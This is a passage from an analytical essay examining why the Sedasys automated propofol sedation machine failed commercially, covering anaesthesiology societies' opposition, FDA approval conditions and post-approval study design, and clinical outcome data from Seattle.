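So the FDA was considering Sedasys and the warning at the same time. According to BioSpace's *Ethicon, Inc. Endo-Surgery Pleads With FDA Over Device Denial*, Ethicon argued that the two questions were separate, because FDA policy allows a device's label to differ from the drug's under certain conditions. Even so, approving Sedasys on Ethicon's terms would have required an exception to a warning the agency was about to reaffirm.

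### What the societies did about Sedasys

The ASA opposed Sedasys at the FDA advisory panel's meeting in May 2009 and in a letter to the agency. When the FDA refused approval the following year, the society announced its support for the decision, according to Becker's Hospital Review. So the claim that the profession opposed the device is true, and the ASA was open about its opposition.

After the approval in May 2013, the two professional bodies responded differently. The American Association of Nurse Anesthetists (AANA), with 45,000 members, shared the ASA's concern about loss of consciousness and maintained that hands-on care from a nurse anaesthetist or an anaesthesiologist was still the safest option.

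Becker's ASC reported in *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* that the ASA had set up a committee to review the FDA's restrictions on use. The ASA also planned to have its chief executive and its head of advocacy talk to Johnson and Johnson about supervision, training and the follow-up studies, and to work more closely with the FDA on future devices.

That October, the society held a special session on Sedasys at its annual meeting in San Francisco. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2013) advertised it as advice on bringing the machine into practice "in the safest and most efficient fashion". One of the two panellists was Randy Hickle, the machine's inventor. *ASA Releases Guidance on Sedation Using SEDASYS System* (Becker's ASC) reports that the society also published recommendations for anaesthesiologists and for directors of anaesthesia services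 at hospitals that planned to use such machines.

Frankel interprets this as a change of tactics, in which the ASA dropped its outright opposition once approval looked certain and pushed for restrictive guidelines instead. This may be right, but a society that sincerely thought the machine was risky would probably have done the same. The ASA also invited the inventor to address thousands of potential opponents, which would be odd if it were running a boycott.

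### Income as a motive

Anaesthesia professionals had a lot of money at stake in total. Frankel cites an estimate that anaesthesia services for colonoscopies cost $1.1 billion in 2009. The Wall Street Journal gave a similar figure and attributed it to a RAND study that Johnson and Johnson had sponsored. According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *2013 Annual Report* (2013), the society had more than 52,000 members. A rough average is therefore:

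$1.1 billion ÷ 52,000 ≈ $21,000 per member per year

This is about 8% of the median salary that Frankel quotes. The true average was probably lower in 2009, because nurse anaesthetists and management companies took some of the money and practices had costs to cover. The potential loss also varied widely, from almost nothing for an anaesthesiologist who worked mainly in heart surgery to much of the business of a practice that staffed endoscopy units. The total was growing, because anaesthesia professionals were attending a rising share of colonoscopies.

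The ASA had the means to defend its members' income. In 2013 its political action committee, which raises money for election campaigns, was the largest of any American physicians' group. That year the society also fought a plan to let nurse anaesthetists work independently in hospitals for military veterans. Its annual report does not mention Sedasys among the year's advocacy achievements, although a society would be unlikely to list a defeat there. This record is evidence that the ASA could lobby and often did, but not that it used these resources against Sedasys.

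The AANA's statement contains the clearest sign of commercial thinking. Alongside its safety concerns, the association made two points that have little to do with whether a patient will stop breathing. It said that the need to have an anaesthesia professional available "generally limits the machine's utility and cost-effectiveness", and that studies had shown its own members to be good value.

Johnson and Johnson gave the profession reason to worry. Paul Bruggeman, the general manager of Sedasys, told Frankel that the machine's narrow approved use was "comforting to anesthesiologists", but in the same article he said that an anaesthesiologist no longer needed to take part.

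Leaders of the profession denied feeling threatened. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, co-chair of the ASA's Sedasys committee, had doubts about how the machine would turn out but told Frankel it was not a threat to the specialty: "Boy, I just don't see it." Rebecca Twersky, the other co-chair, called Sedasys a disruptive innovation and added that "we're not going away".

Anaesthesia professionals had already objected to non-specialists giving propofol by hand before Sedasys reached the FDA, so they did not invent their safety argument to stop a machine. They could still have had a financial motive, because endoscopists who give propofol themselves also compete with anaesthesiologists. The FDA's similar safety concerns are more significant, because the agency earns nothing from sedating patients.

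Sedasys did not always replace a specialist. Michael Basista, a gastroenterologist in Toledo, had trouble finding an anaesthesiologist at a short-staffed hospital and usually sedated patients with drugs such as midazolam. There, the machine mostly replaced older drugs and took little work from anyone. During its appeal, Ethicon said that most gastroenterologists nationwide did not have broad access to anaesthesiologists, though this became less true as anaesthesia services spread.

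Anaesthetists also helped to create Sedasys, so the profession was not united. Ethicon's advisers included Egan, who researched anaesthetic drugs. Michel Struys, whose group had tested a BIS-controlled loop, co-wrote the report of an early feasibility study. Egan cites a 2001 study in the journal *Anesthesiology* for the handset test of responsiveness. Egan's essay appeared on the website of the International Society for Anaesthetic Pharmacology, which seems to have been the independent body that designed the training course. Egan hoped that Sedasys would lead the two specialties to collaborate, but listed payment and politics among the elements of the propofol controversy.

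Some anaesthetists have been much more enthusiastic about automation. Mark Ansermino, a children's anaesthesiologist in Vancouver who co-created the automated system iControl-RP, was "convinced the machine can do better than human anesthesiologists", according to DocCheck's *Rise of the Machines*.

Anaesthetists' enthusiasm for building their own systems counts against the idea that the profession simply fears machines. However, most of those systems left an anaesthetist in charge, while Sedasys was designed for rooms without one. A profession would welcome the first arrangement and resist the second if it were protecting its income, or if it believed that only its members could reliably rescue a patient. The two motives would lead to almost the same behaviour, and both were probably at work.

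### Whether opposition caused the failure

Opposition could have stopped Sedasys by influencing either the FDA or the hospitals that might have bought it.

In the first round at the FDA, the advisory Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel heard the ASA's objections and still voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions. The panel's members presumably included people from the specialty.

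The FDA's device centre then went against the panel. According to the FDA's notice of the appeal hearing, the centre argued that so many patients became too deeply sedated that Sedasys would have to be restricted to people trained in general anaesthesia. The ASA held the same view. But the drug's label already contained that restriction, and the centre had seen the oversedation in the trial data, so the ASA is unlikely to have created the centre's doubts, though it may have strengthened them. Regulators in Europe and Canada approved the machine within three months of the FDA's refusal, which could reflect the ASA's influence in Washington or simply a more cautious American agency.

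If Frankel is right that the ASA gave up its opposition because approval was coming, the society was following the FDA by then. At most, its campaign helped to delay Sedasys by about three years. Such a delay can damage a product, but it does not explain why hospitals bought so few machines afterwards.

In the best-known official verdict on Sedasys, the NCSES, the US government's science-statistics centre, puts more of the blame on the ASA. It includes Sedasys in a set of case studies of failed innovations and lists the cause of failure as "no market demand", under which it places the ASA's opposition and the rule that the machine could only reduce the dose. It also links the ASA's opposition to the restriction of Sedasys to a few routine procedures. It concludes that companies should not develop products that need the approval of expert groups or regulators without their input or support.

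This verdict adds little independent evidence. The NCSES and the research institute SRI International compiled it in 2020 from open-access articles. They name mostly press outlets as sources, including the New York Times, Fast Company and MIT Technology Review. The list may cover the whole set of case studies, since it also includes Defense News, which is unlikely to have reported on colonoscopy. If the compilers took a claim about the ASA from the press, that claim can't independently confirm the press's version.

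Ethicon appears to have chosen the narrow use of Sedasys before it applied for approval, though Frankel and Gizmodo likewise present it as something Johnson and Johnson conceded to win approval. According to the FDA's notice, Ethicon's March 2008 application already limited the proposed use to colonoscopy and upper endoscopy in adults of ASA class I or II. The 2007 trial had covered only those two procedures. Ethicon may have proposed a narrow use because it expected resistance, but the evidence it had collected would not have supported a wider one.

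The lesson about expert input does not fit well either, because Ethicon had anaesthetists among its advisers and consulted the FDA early. It lacked the support of the specialty's main society, a different problem that consultation might not have solved.

It is harder to tell how often resistance inside hospitals worked. Becker's ASC reported "tremendous pushback" from anaesthesiologists against the sale and marketing of Sedasys, but gave no examples. Frankel reports that Joseph Sferra, the head of surgical services at the Toledo hospital, had to overcome staff objections before the hospital could bring in the machine. But reporters visited hospitals that had bought Sedasys, so they would have missed any where anaesthesiologists had prevented a purchase.

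The company chose to introduce Sedasys slowly, so the small number of buyers is not a reliable measure of resistance. Mahmoud and Mason don't mention opposition in explaining the failure. They give three reasons, which all concern how the machine worked and how deeply it could sedate patients. Both writers are anaesthesiologists, so they might be inclined to overlook their own profession's part, but their reasons are specific enough to check against what users needed.

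The profession's greatest power over hospitals probably came from the terms of Sedasys's approval. An anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available wherever a team used the machine, so in practice a hospital needed the cooperation of the people it was supposed to replace. An anaesthesia department that disliked Sedasys could obstruct its use without campaigning against it, by saying that no staff were available.

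## The view that the approval conditions removed the reason to buy

The rule requiring an anaesthesia professional on site also supports an explanation that blames the FDA. On this view, the reason to buy Sedasys was to let nurses give propofol without a specialist, but the FDA allowed it only in places that had a specialist anyway. *Robotic Anesthesia: How is it Going to Change Our Practice?* (2014) makes a similar argument about the whole field, saying that automated anaesthesia is limited by "the present regulatory hurdles" rather than by its performance or safety.

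### From first inquiry to refusal

Ethicon submitted a plan for its feasibility studies in July 2005, more than three years after its first inquiry. The FDA received the application for approval in March 2008. Two weeks later, it granted expedited review because Sedasys might offer a viable alternative to the usual ways of sedating endoscopy patients, but approval still took five years.

| Stage | Ended on | Months |
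|---|---|---|
| Application to advisory panel | 28 May 2009 | 14 |
| Panel to refusal | 26 February 2010 | 9 |
| Refusal to end of appeal | 28 November 2011 | 21 |
| End of appeal to "approvable" letter | 29 February 2012 | 3 |
| "Approvable" letter to approval | 3 May 2013 | 14 |

The advisory panel that backed approval also voted on conditions. All ten members wanted a three-person team in which one person, with at least a nurse's training, only monitored the machine and managed the patient's airway. Nine wanted users to train at an accredited facility. Nine also wanted a follow-up study and a controlled launch, with one abstention, so the company's slow start in 2014 may be partly due to the panel. The panel favoured excluding patients over 70 by 6 votes to 4. It did not ask for an anaesthesia professional on site.

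Nine months later, the FDA's device centre gave three grounds for refusing approval. First, given the episodes of oversedation in the trial, it saw no justification for letting more kinds of staff give propofol than the drug's label allowed. Second, Ethicon had neither run nor proposed a study of its training course. Third, extra teaching in airway management, which was also untested, was not enough to make propofol safe when given by people without training in general anaesthesia.

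So the centre's objections were mainly about the users. It did not ask Ethicon to redesign the pump or the monitors, and changing the software would not have resolved its second and third objections.

### The drug's label and the device's

The first ground arose because different parts of the FDA regulate drugs and devices. Ethicon wanted the Sedasys label to allow nurses without training in general anaesthesia to give propofol. The drug's label rules this out, so the FDA instructions on the machine would have contradicted those on the vial.

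An ordinary infusion pump doesn't create this conflict, because its maker doesn't have to specify who gives which drug. Ethicon had to specify both for Sedasys, which the FDA calls the first device to "expand the group of healthcare providers who may administer propofol" in endoscopy.

Ethicon's case also relied partly on the drug's approval. The FDA judged the 2007 trial on safety and treated effectiveness as secondary, because its drug centre had already found propofol safe and effective for sedation at the doses Sedasys gave. Ethicon therefore did not have to prove that propofol sedates people. But the drug centre's finding came with a restriction on who should give the drug, which Ethicon did not want applied to Sedasys.

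The eventual compromise followed the drug's label only in part. The team member giving the sedation would have no other duties, and so would take no part in the procedure, as the label requires. Instead of training in general anaesthesia, that person would take a short course in moderate sedation, and a fully trained professional would stay nearby until studies had shown that the course was good enough. The FDA describes this as "consistent with the propofol labeling", which overstates the match, since the label calls for training in general anaesthesia.

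### An appeal without a hearing

Ethicon could have answered the refusal with new evidence about training, but according to The Hospitalist, it chose not to address the FDA's points and treated the letter as a formal denial, which gave it the right to appeal. FDAnews' *Hamburg Agrees to Hear Appeal of Rejection of Ethicon Device* reports that only one other company had appealed directly to the FDA's commissioner in 20 years, and that company had lost.

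Ethicon filed its appeal in March 2010. The FDA agreed in November to hear it, but the hearing was not due until December 2011. Nine outside experts would have advised on the disputes over oversedation, the control group and training, according to the FDA's hearing notice.

Ethicon withdrew a week after that notice appeared, so the FDA cancelled the meeting. The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J's Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input* reported that the two sides had reached an understanding and that the agency would review the application again. Three months later, the FDA told Ethicon that Sedasys was approvable.

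The appeal took up 21 of the 61 months between application and approval. Ethicon chose to appeal, but the FDA took more than seven months to accept the case and another 13 to reach a hearing date. Ethicon also gave up its chance of a public ruling on whether the machine needed a specialist nearby.

The approvable letter did not settle the conditions of approval. The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Sedasys Sedation System Now "Approvable," Though Some Questions Remain* reported that Johnson and Johnson's chief financial officer, Dominic Caruso, told investors in April 2012 that the FDA still had questions about follow-up data, user training and monitoring after launch. These questions took another year to settle.

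### What the FDA allowed

The approval of May 2013 set five main limits.

| Limit | Detail |
|---|---|
| Healthy patients | Adults in ASA class I or II |
| Two procedures | Colonoscopy and upper endoscopy |
| Depth | Minimal to moderate sedation |
| A dedicated, trained team member | Gives the sedation and takes no part in the procedure |
| An anaesthesia professional immediately available | On site and able to respond to an emergency |

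Ethicon itself had proposed the first three conditions. The 2007 trial had also admitted class III patients, but only 28 of the 1,000 patients were in that class, too few to support a wider approval.

The FDA was more lenient than its panel in some respects. It dropped the age limit, relying on the ASA classes instead, and it did not require a three-person team as long as the person giving the sedation had no other task. The required course combined online teaching with five simulated scenarios and covered propofol's pharmacology, high-risk patients, capnography, and how to deal with a blocked airway or weak breathing. The FDA thought the course went beyond the sedation training gastroenterology teams usually received.

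The on-site rule was the major addition. The FDA expected Ethicon to write the rule into its contract with every facility that took the machine, so a clinic without an anaesthesia professional could not buy Sedasys and ignore it. Johnson & Johnson announced that it would offer the system only to facilities that met the rule.

### What the rule cost different buyers

Ethicon designed Sedasys to give propofol "without the need for a clinician trained in general anesthesia", in the words of AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. If a buyer had to employ such a clinician anyway, any saving from the machine depended on how many rooms the clinician could cover.

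Suppose an anaesthesia professional costs C a day and each endoscopy room treats n patients a day. With a professional in every room, the cost per patient is:

C ÷ n

With Sedasys in k rooms and one professional on call for all of them, it is:

C ÷ (k × n)

The machine saves nothing on staff if each anaesthesia professional covers one room, but saves three quarters of the professional's cost per room if each covers four. The FDA required the professional to be on site and immediately available, but not necessarily in the room, and its definition set no maximum number of rooms. A large hospital with anaesthetists already working in nearby operating theatres might have met the rule at little extra cost, as long as one of them could leave at short notice.

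The case for buying Sedasys was much weaker for a small clinic that had no anaesthesia staff and whose nurses gave midazolam and an opioid. The clinic paid nothing for specialists, and the rule meant it would have to start paying for one in order to use a machine intended to avoid the need for them.

The explanation therefore fits clinics well but hospitals poorly. The two best-documented users, in Seattle and Toledo, were hospitals, as one would expect if the on-site rule shut clinics out. But many other American hospitals also had anaesthetists on site and did not buy the machine, so something else must have put them off. Mahmoud and Mason do not include the on-site rule among their three reasons for the failure. They do blame the limit to moderate sedation, which was also a condition of approval, but Ethicon had asked for it.

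### The alarm study

The FDA ordered two follow-up studies and said that the results would determine whether it could drop the on-site rule.

The smaller study tested whether trained teams responded to the machine's alarms. Ethicon was to enrol 866 patients, which would leave about 840 after dropouts. Observers would record every fall in blood oxygen to 92% (a yellow alarm) or 85% (a red one). The team had to assess the patient urgently after a yellow alarm and give appropriate treatment after a red one. The FDA expected a response to every alarm, and a single failure confirmed by a committee could keep the on-site rule in place.

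How hard this was to pass depends on the number of alarms. In the 2007 trial, 7% of Sedasys patients had desaturation below 90%. The same rate would give about 59 such patients among 840, and the yellow alarm went off at a higher oxygen level than that, so 100 alarms is a reasonable round number. If a team responds to each alarm with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of missing none is:

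q¹⁰⁰

A team that responds to 99% of alarms would pass only 37% of the time, and one that responds to 99.9% would pass 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a team could miss no more than about 1 alarm in 2,000.

In practice the test may have been easier than this. Looking urgently at the patient counted as an adequate response to a yellow alarm, and people tend to be attentive when they know someone is recording their responses. Still, the rule allowed no misses, so one missed response in one room could decide the result.

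### The rescue study

Ethicon was to enrol 7,430 patients in the larger study, which measured how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient. A rescue counted only if the patient was oversedated, the endoscopy team could not manage the airway or breathing, and the professional had to intervene by hand. The study would fail if there were two rescues, or one that an investigation traced to a deficiency in the training.

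The FDA wanted 99% confidence that the true rate was no higher than 1 in 1,000. If each of n patients has a chance p of needing a rescue, the chance of seeing one rescue or none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With n = 7,430 and p = 0.001, this comes to:

0.0006 + 0.0044 = 0.0050

A machine with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would therefore have had only a 0.5% chance of finishing the study with fewer than two rescues, and a machine with a higher rate would have had a smaller chance. The figure of 7,430 almost certainly comes from using a two-sided 99% confidence interval, which leaves 0.5% at each end.

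The study was therefore very likely to catch a dangerous machine, but also quite likely to fail a fairly safe one. At a true rate of 1 in 5,000, the expected number of rescues is 7,430 ÷ 5,000 = 1.49. The chance of none is 22.6% and the chance of exactly one is 33.6%, so the machine has at most a 56% chance of passing.

| True rate of rescue | Expected rescues | Chance of two or more | Chance of at least one |
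|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3.7 | 89% | 98% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.5 | 44% | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 | 17% | 52% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.4 | 5% | 31% |

The last two columns show the range of possible failure rates. The third column applies if investigators never blamed the training for a first rescue, and the fourth applies if they always did. A machine five times safer than the FDA's threshold could therefore fail between 44% and 77% of the time.

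Nobody knows what the true rate would have been. In the worldwide series of endoscopists giving propofol, about 1 patient in 59,000 needed a breathing tube, which is perhaps the closest match for a rescue that the team could not manage. A Sedasys team as good as those endoscopists would almost certainly have passed, but the FDA worried that people who had just finished a short course might not be as good.

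Ethicon had to pass both studies. If the true rescue rate had been 1 in 5,000 and the team had a 99.5% chance of responding to each of 100 alarms, Ethicon's chance of passing both would have been about one in three.

The 44% chance of failure was due to the study's size. A study of 15,000 patients that allowed up to five rescues would have given the FDA at least as much protection against a machine with a rescue rate of 1 in 1,000, and a machine with a rate of 1 in 5,000 would have failed only about 8% of the time. But Ethicon would have had to follow twice as many patients.

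### Fifty-one patients

Neither study seems to have reported results. The FDA set up its database of such studies to share information, including interim or final findings, according to the agency's *Post-Approval Studies Program*, but the Sedasys entry has no findings.

The alarm study at least began. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*, a copy of the public trial record, lists 51 patients enrolled at one site, about 6% of the plan. Even with no rescues and no missed alarms, 51 patients would be far too few to justify lifting the rule. By the rule of three, the true rescue rate could still be as high as about 1 in 17. The study also excluded anyone with a body mass index of 35 or more, so it would not have filled the gap in the evidence on heavier patients.

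Both studies started late. The approval order cited protocols from March 2013, but Ethicon did not submit protocols for the FDA's final agreement until May 2014. The FDA approved one in October, according to the Beudamed record *P080009 S002*, and the other on 3 November, according to *P080009 S003*. Sales began three weeks before the second approval and ended about 16 months after it.

Critics of the conditions can point to a circular problem. To get the on-site rule lifted, Ethicon needed evidence from thousands of patients. That evidence had to come from hospitals using Sedasys under the rule, but the rule gave them less reason to use it. The clinics with most to gain from dropping the rule could not contribute any patients.

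The circle made enrolment harder, but not impossible. Enrolling 7,430 patients in 16 months at five hospitals meant about 93 per hospital each month, or four to five every working day. A busy endoscopy unit could manage that if it used the machine routinely. The alarm study had 51 patients, which suggests that Ethicon never got close to this pace, though some of the hospitals may have started late or used Sedasys outside the study. The rule may have discouraged Ethicon as much as its customers, because the company had to pay for two demanding studies before it could sell to most clinics.

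### The case for staged permission

The FDA's defence is that it did not know whether the machine was safe without a specialist nearby, and that it gave permission in stages while it found out.

This defence is strong because having an anaesthetist on site also made the measurement possible. If a team lost control of a patient's airway in a clinic without an anaesthetist, the patient might die or suffer brain damage. In a hospital with one on site, the anaesthetist would probably rescue the patient and the study would record the event. The FDA could learn how often teams got into trouble without waiting for patients to die. Some of the circularity was therefore unavoidable, because the study could count these rescues only where an anaesthetist was available to perform them.

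The FDA had earlier eased supervision in stages, requiring an anaesthesiologist in the room for the feasibility studies but not for the 2007 trial. The on-site rule tightened supervision again. The oversedation in the trial gave the agency a reason for the change, but the rule must have frustrated a company that had completed the trial without a specialist and without serious harm.

The device centre had earlier held that only people trained in general anaesthesia should use Sedasys, which would have defeated the device's purpose. Requiring a specialist nearby was a large concession by comparison.

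A regulator that grants permission in stages still has to give the company a realistic way to reach the next stage. The on-site rule was a sensible precaution, but the pass marks were too strict for studies of that size. A company with a good machine could have done everything the FDA asked and still had a substantial chance of not reaching the next stage.

The FDA still asks for evidence after devices reach the market. Another FDA list of required studies includes two on systems that dose insulin automatically. The agency ordered a study of the iLet dosing software in March 2024 and marks that study as delayed. It ordered a study of the DEKA Loop in May 2025, which is under way.

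### The 2023 guidance

When Ethicon developed Sedasys, the FDA had no general guidance for physiologic closed-loop devices. It held a public workshop on them in October 2015, while Sedasys was still on sale, and published draft guidance in 2021. It issued the final version, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, on 29 September 2023.

The guidance covers devices that use a sensor on the patient to adjust a drug, gas or other treatment automatically. Its examples include anaesthesia machines that adjust an inhaled anaesthetic using its concentration in the breath, and pumps that adjust an infused anaesthetic using the EEG. It would probably cover Sedasys too, because Sedasys reduced propofol delivery in response to its monitors.

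The FDA now asks companies to consider hazards from the patient, the device and the way people use it. It specifically warns about flawed algorithms, machines whose workings users cannot follow, and automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system without checking. Automation bias would have been a concern with Sedasys because the pump could stop itself.

Companies should then explain how they designed and tested the controller, sensors, pump, safety features and user interface. Testing can include animals and simulated patients. In "hardware-in-the-loop" testing, engineers connect the real device to a computer model of a patient to see how it handles a blocked sensor or an unusually sensitive person without endangering anyone. The FDA also recommends tests with users and discusses training as part of them.

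The FDA accepted Ethicon's usability testing of the whole system, which involved 25 nurses. The dispute that led to the refusal was about whether training prepared such users for an oversedated patient. If the agency had published its advice on training a decade earlier, Ethicon might have tested its training course before applying instead of arguing about it afterwards.

The guidance would not have solved the other problems. Simulated patients can show how a controller behaves in thousands of cases, but not how often a tired nurse fails to open a real airway, so measuring rare harm would still have required a large study. The recommendations are not binding and cannot change a drug's label, so a company that wanted nurses to give propofol by machine would still have to persuade the FDA to depart from the restriction on who may give it.

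The FDA also left machine learning out of the guidance. A company whose controller learns from data should discuss its design and test plan with the agency individually, as Ethicon did in its six meetings before the trials.

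## The view that the machine did not suit endoscopy units

Hospitals with anaesthetists in the building could often meet the on-site rule cheaply, but nearly all of them did not adopt Sedasys. Some anaesthetists blame the machine's design. Mahmoud and Mason give three reasons for the failure, citing a single source for all three: Sedasys could lower the dose but not raise it, its dosing schedule was too slow for most diagnostic upper endoscopies, and it satisfied neither patients nor clinicians because it was limited to moderate sedation. Goudra and colleagues had warned in 2014, before the launch, that endoscopists often need deep sedation to finish a procedure.

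### The safety rules behind the complaints

Sedasys left dose increases to people so that a slipped sensor could not cause an overdose. The endoscopist had to notice that the patient was uncomfortable and tell the nurse, who entered a higher rate. An anaesthesia professional raises the dose without being asked, and can give more propofol before the endoscope reaches a painful bend. But a nurse giving midazolam also waits for an order and injects the drug by hand, so in this respect Sedasys was no worse than the older method.

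The slow start came from the rules that allow for propofol's delayed effect. The loading dose took three minutes, and the nurse then had to wait three minutes between rate increases. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) reports that no single increase could exceed 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min) and that the rate could never exceed 200. If a nurse started at 75, the highest initial rate, and requested the largest possible increase as soon as the loading dose ended and every three minutes after that, the rate would reach 125 three minutes after the loading dose began, 175 after six minutes and 200 after nine.

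In *An assessment of computer-assisted personalized sedation*, Pambianco, Whitten and colleagues reported on the 48 patients in the feasibility study whom endoscopy teams had sedated. Upper endoscopies took about two and a half minutes on average. The teams gave fentanyl three minutes before starting propofol, and the loading dose added to the wait, so preparation could take more than twice as long as the procedure.

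A delay of a few minutes per patient matters in a busy unit. If a room handles one upper endoscopy every 15 minutes, it can do 32 in an eight-hour day. Adding three minutes for each patient cuts that to 26. A nurse could recover some of the time by starting the infusion while the doctor got ready. Midazolam also takes time to work, so the delay is most obvious in comparison with an anaesthesia professional, who can inject propofol by hand and have the patient asleep within a minute.

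The conditions of its approval and the handset test both limited Sedasys to moderate sedation. A deeply sedated patient cannot answer the handset, and Sedasys restricted rate increases when answers came slowly or not at all. This would have hindered a team that wanted deep sedation.

Sedasys's alarms were also set cautiously. During a colonoscopy in Toledo described in the Americus Times-Recorder, the machine twice gave an alarm about the patient's blood oxygen, and each time a nurse told her to take a deep breath. The reporter thought an anaesthesiologist would have allowed more leeway. However, anaesthesiologists who reviewed more than 21,000 of the machine's decisions in the feasibility studies agreed with every clinically significant one, according to Pambianco and colleagues.

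### A year at Virginia Mason

The fullest record of routine use comes from Virginia Mason in Seattle, which started with two machines in September 2014. By December it had seven and was using them for almost all low-risk outpatients having colonoscopy or upper endoscopy.

Lin and colleagues compared 2,677 colonoscopies from the first year with 2,286 that the same 17 endoscopists had done with midazolam and fentanyl in the year before. A second paper, *Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation for Esophagogastroduodenoscopy Is Effective, Efficient, and Safe* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2019), covers 926 upper endoscopies.

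| Result | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, older drugs | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, older drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures completed | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Average procedure time | 22.2 minutes | 22.8 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Average recovery time | 31.0 minutes | 45.6 minutes | 31.7 minutes | 52.4 minutes |

After colonoscopy, 83.3% of Sedasys patients were awake when they reached the recovery room, compared with 49.2% of those given the older drugs. The gap in recovery time would probably have been wider if patients could have left once they were alert, but they still had to get dressed, hear their results and wait for someone to take them home.

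These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the machine was inefficient for short procedures. Upper endoscopy patients spent about 21 minutes less in recovery, a bigger reduction than after colonoscopy. But Lin and colleagues timed colonoscopies from the insertion of the endoscope to its withdrawal, which leaves out any wait for the loading dose, the delay that critics complain about. If the upper endoscopy paper used the same definition, its 6.6 minutes also leave out this wait.

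There is indirect evidence that the slow start did not hold up the unit. Overtime in the recovery room fell by 32% even though the unit did more procedures. The nurses were anxious about Sedasys at first but later became its strongest supporters. Most staff were comfortable using it for colonoscopy by the end of the second month, though upper endoscopy took longer to learn.

The record of complications shows why.

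| Event with Sedasys | Colonoscopy (2,677) | Upper endoscopy (926) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked agitation or discomfort from too little sedation | 4 (0.1%) | 15 (1.6%) |
| Mild fall in blood oxygen | 20 (0.7%) | 11 (1.2%) |
| Low blood pressure without symptoms | 21 (0.8%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Ventilation by mask for less than a minute | 2 (0.07%) | 6 (0.6%) |

Too little sedation was about 11 times as common in upper endoscopy as in colonoscopy, and mask ventilation about 9 times as common. In a procedure of six or seven minutes, a team has little time to find the right dose and can easily give too little or too much. This supports the critics on upper endoscopy, although almost 98% of those patients had neither marked agitation nor a fall in oxygen serious enough to need a mask.

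Six cases of mask ventilation is also more than would be expected from the worldwide series of endoscopists giving propofol by hand. The rate in that series was about 1 in 1,000 upper endoscopies. At that rate, six or more cases among 926 patients would occur by chance only about once in 2,500 times. The comparison is rough because the worldwide series relied on endoscopists' own reports, and a team new to propofol may start mask ventilation sooner. None of the Virginia Mason patients needed a breathing tube or suffered permanent injury from the sedation. In one of the colonoscopy cases, the endoscopist called an anaesthesiologist, but the patient recovered before the anaesthesiologist had to intervene.

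### How far to trust the Seattle results

Comparing one year with the year before is risky because a hospital may change its staffing or discharge habits in the meantime. The Sedasys colonoscopy group also had fewer patients in the healthiest class, ASA I (31%, compared with 46% of the earlier group). That difference would tend to make Sedasys look worse, so it can't easily explain the faster recovery.

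A smaller study from the unit's first three months avoids the problem by comparing patients treated over the same period. Recovery averaged 26.4 minutes for the 244 patients on Sedasys and 39.1 minutes for the 328 on the older drugs. The difference of about 13 minutes is close to the 15 in the larger colonoscopy study. The 2007 randomised trial also found faster recovery, so this benefit is among the best-established findings about Sedasys.

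The complications are harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues could not retrieve complication data for the earlier patients. In the three-month study, 5 of the 244 Sedasys patients were markedly agitated from too little sedation, and 8 of the 328 others were undersedated. Both rates are about 2%, so at least in this small sample, Sedasys undersedated patients no more often than midazolam did.

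Lin and four co-authors were consultants to Sedasys's maker, and the nurses knew which drug each patient had received. Both facts could have biased judgements such as whether a patient was "awake". The consultancies are less likely to have affected completion rates or the times that the unit's software recorded.

Virginia Mason's response to the withdrawal is more persuasive. Andrew Ross, its head of gastroenterology, said in *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny* (Ready, 2016) that the hospital had "a strong interest in continuing to use Sedasys". When that became impossible, the unit programmed ordinary hospital pumps and had nurses follow the same dosing and safety protocol. It had treated more than 200 patients this way by the time Lin and colleagues wrote their paper. The maker had nothing to gain from this, and a unit that had found the dosing rules unworkable would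 be unlikely to copy them.

### Who was satisfied

Mahmoud and Mason claim that Sedasys failed to satisfy patients and providers, but they also state in the same article that both groups were more satisfied with it than with midazolam and fentanyl. The second statement has better support, at least for doctors. In the 2007 trial, doctors doing upper endoscopy rated the sedation 92 out of 100 with Sedasys and 77 with the older drugs, a gap almost as wide as in colonoscopy.

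Patients' ratings differed less between Sedasys and usual care. In colonoscopy they averaged 92.5 with Sedasys and 90.5 with usual care (P = 0.052), and in upper endoscopy 91.0 and 87.9 (P = 0.067). The early study at Virginia Mason found a similar pattern. Ross told Medical Xpress (2015) that clinicians rated Sedasys much higher because they thought the level of sedation was better, while patients rated it slightly higher and focused on their recovery. For upper endoscopy, however, the endoscopists in that study preferred Sedasys only for the recovery process and did not find the sedation easier to give.

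Patients also did not need to be unaware of the procedure to be satisfied. In Pambianco and colleagues' feasibility study, 29 of the 48 patients remembered much or all of it, but average satisfaction was 95 out of 100 in the United States and 90 in Belgium. The patients had agreed to try an experimental machine, so they may have been unusually tolerant.

All of these comparisons are with the older drugs or with nothing, so they do not address the critics' main point that a patient or doctor used to deep sedation from an anaesthesia professional would see Sedasys as a step down.

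### Signs that users wanted more propofol

The extra-dose button let clinicians give propofol faster than the infusion could. One press gave a 70 kg patient 17.5 mg in 14 seconds. Raising the infusion rate by 25 µg/kg/min would take ten minutes to deliver the same amount, not counting the loading dose that came with each increase. In the 2007 trial, clinicians used the button in 77% of colonoscopies, and it supplied 27% of the propofol.

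The infusion alone was not enough for most patients, but the extra doses look more like the intended use, treating brief pain, than an attempt to evade the safety rules. Patients who received any extra doses got about 36 milligrams from them on average, or two presses for a 70 kg patient. A team determined to get round the limits could have pressed six or seven times in ten minutes. The times of the presses would help to settle this, because a cluster at the start would suggest impatience with the loading dose, but the FDA published only totals.

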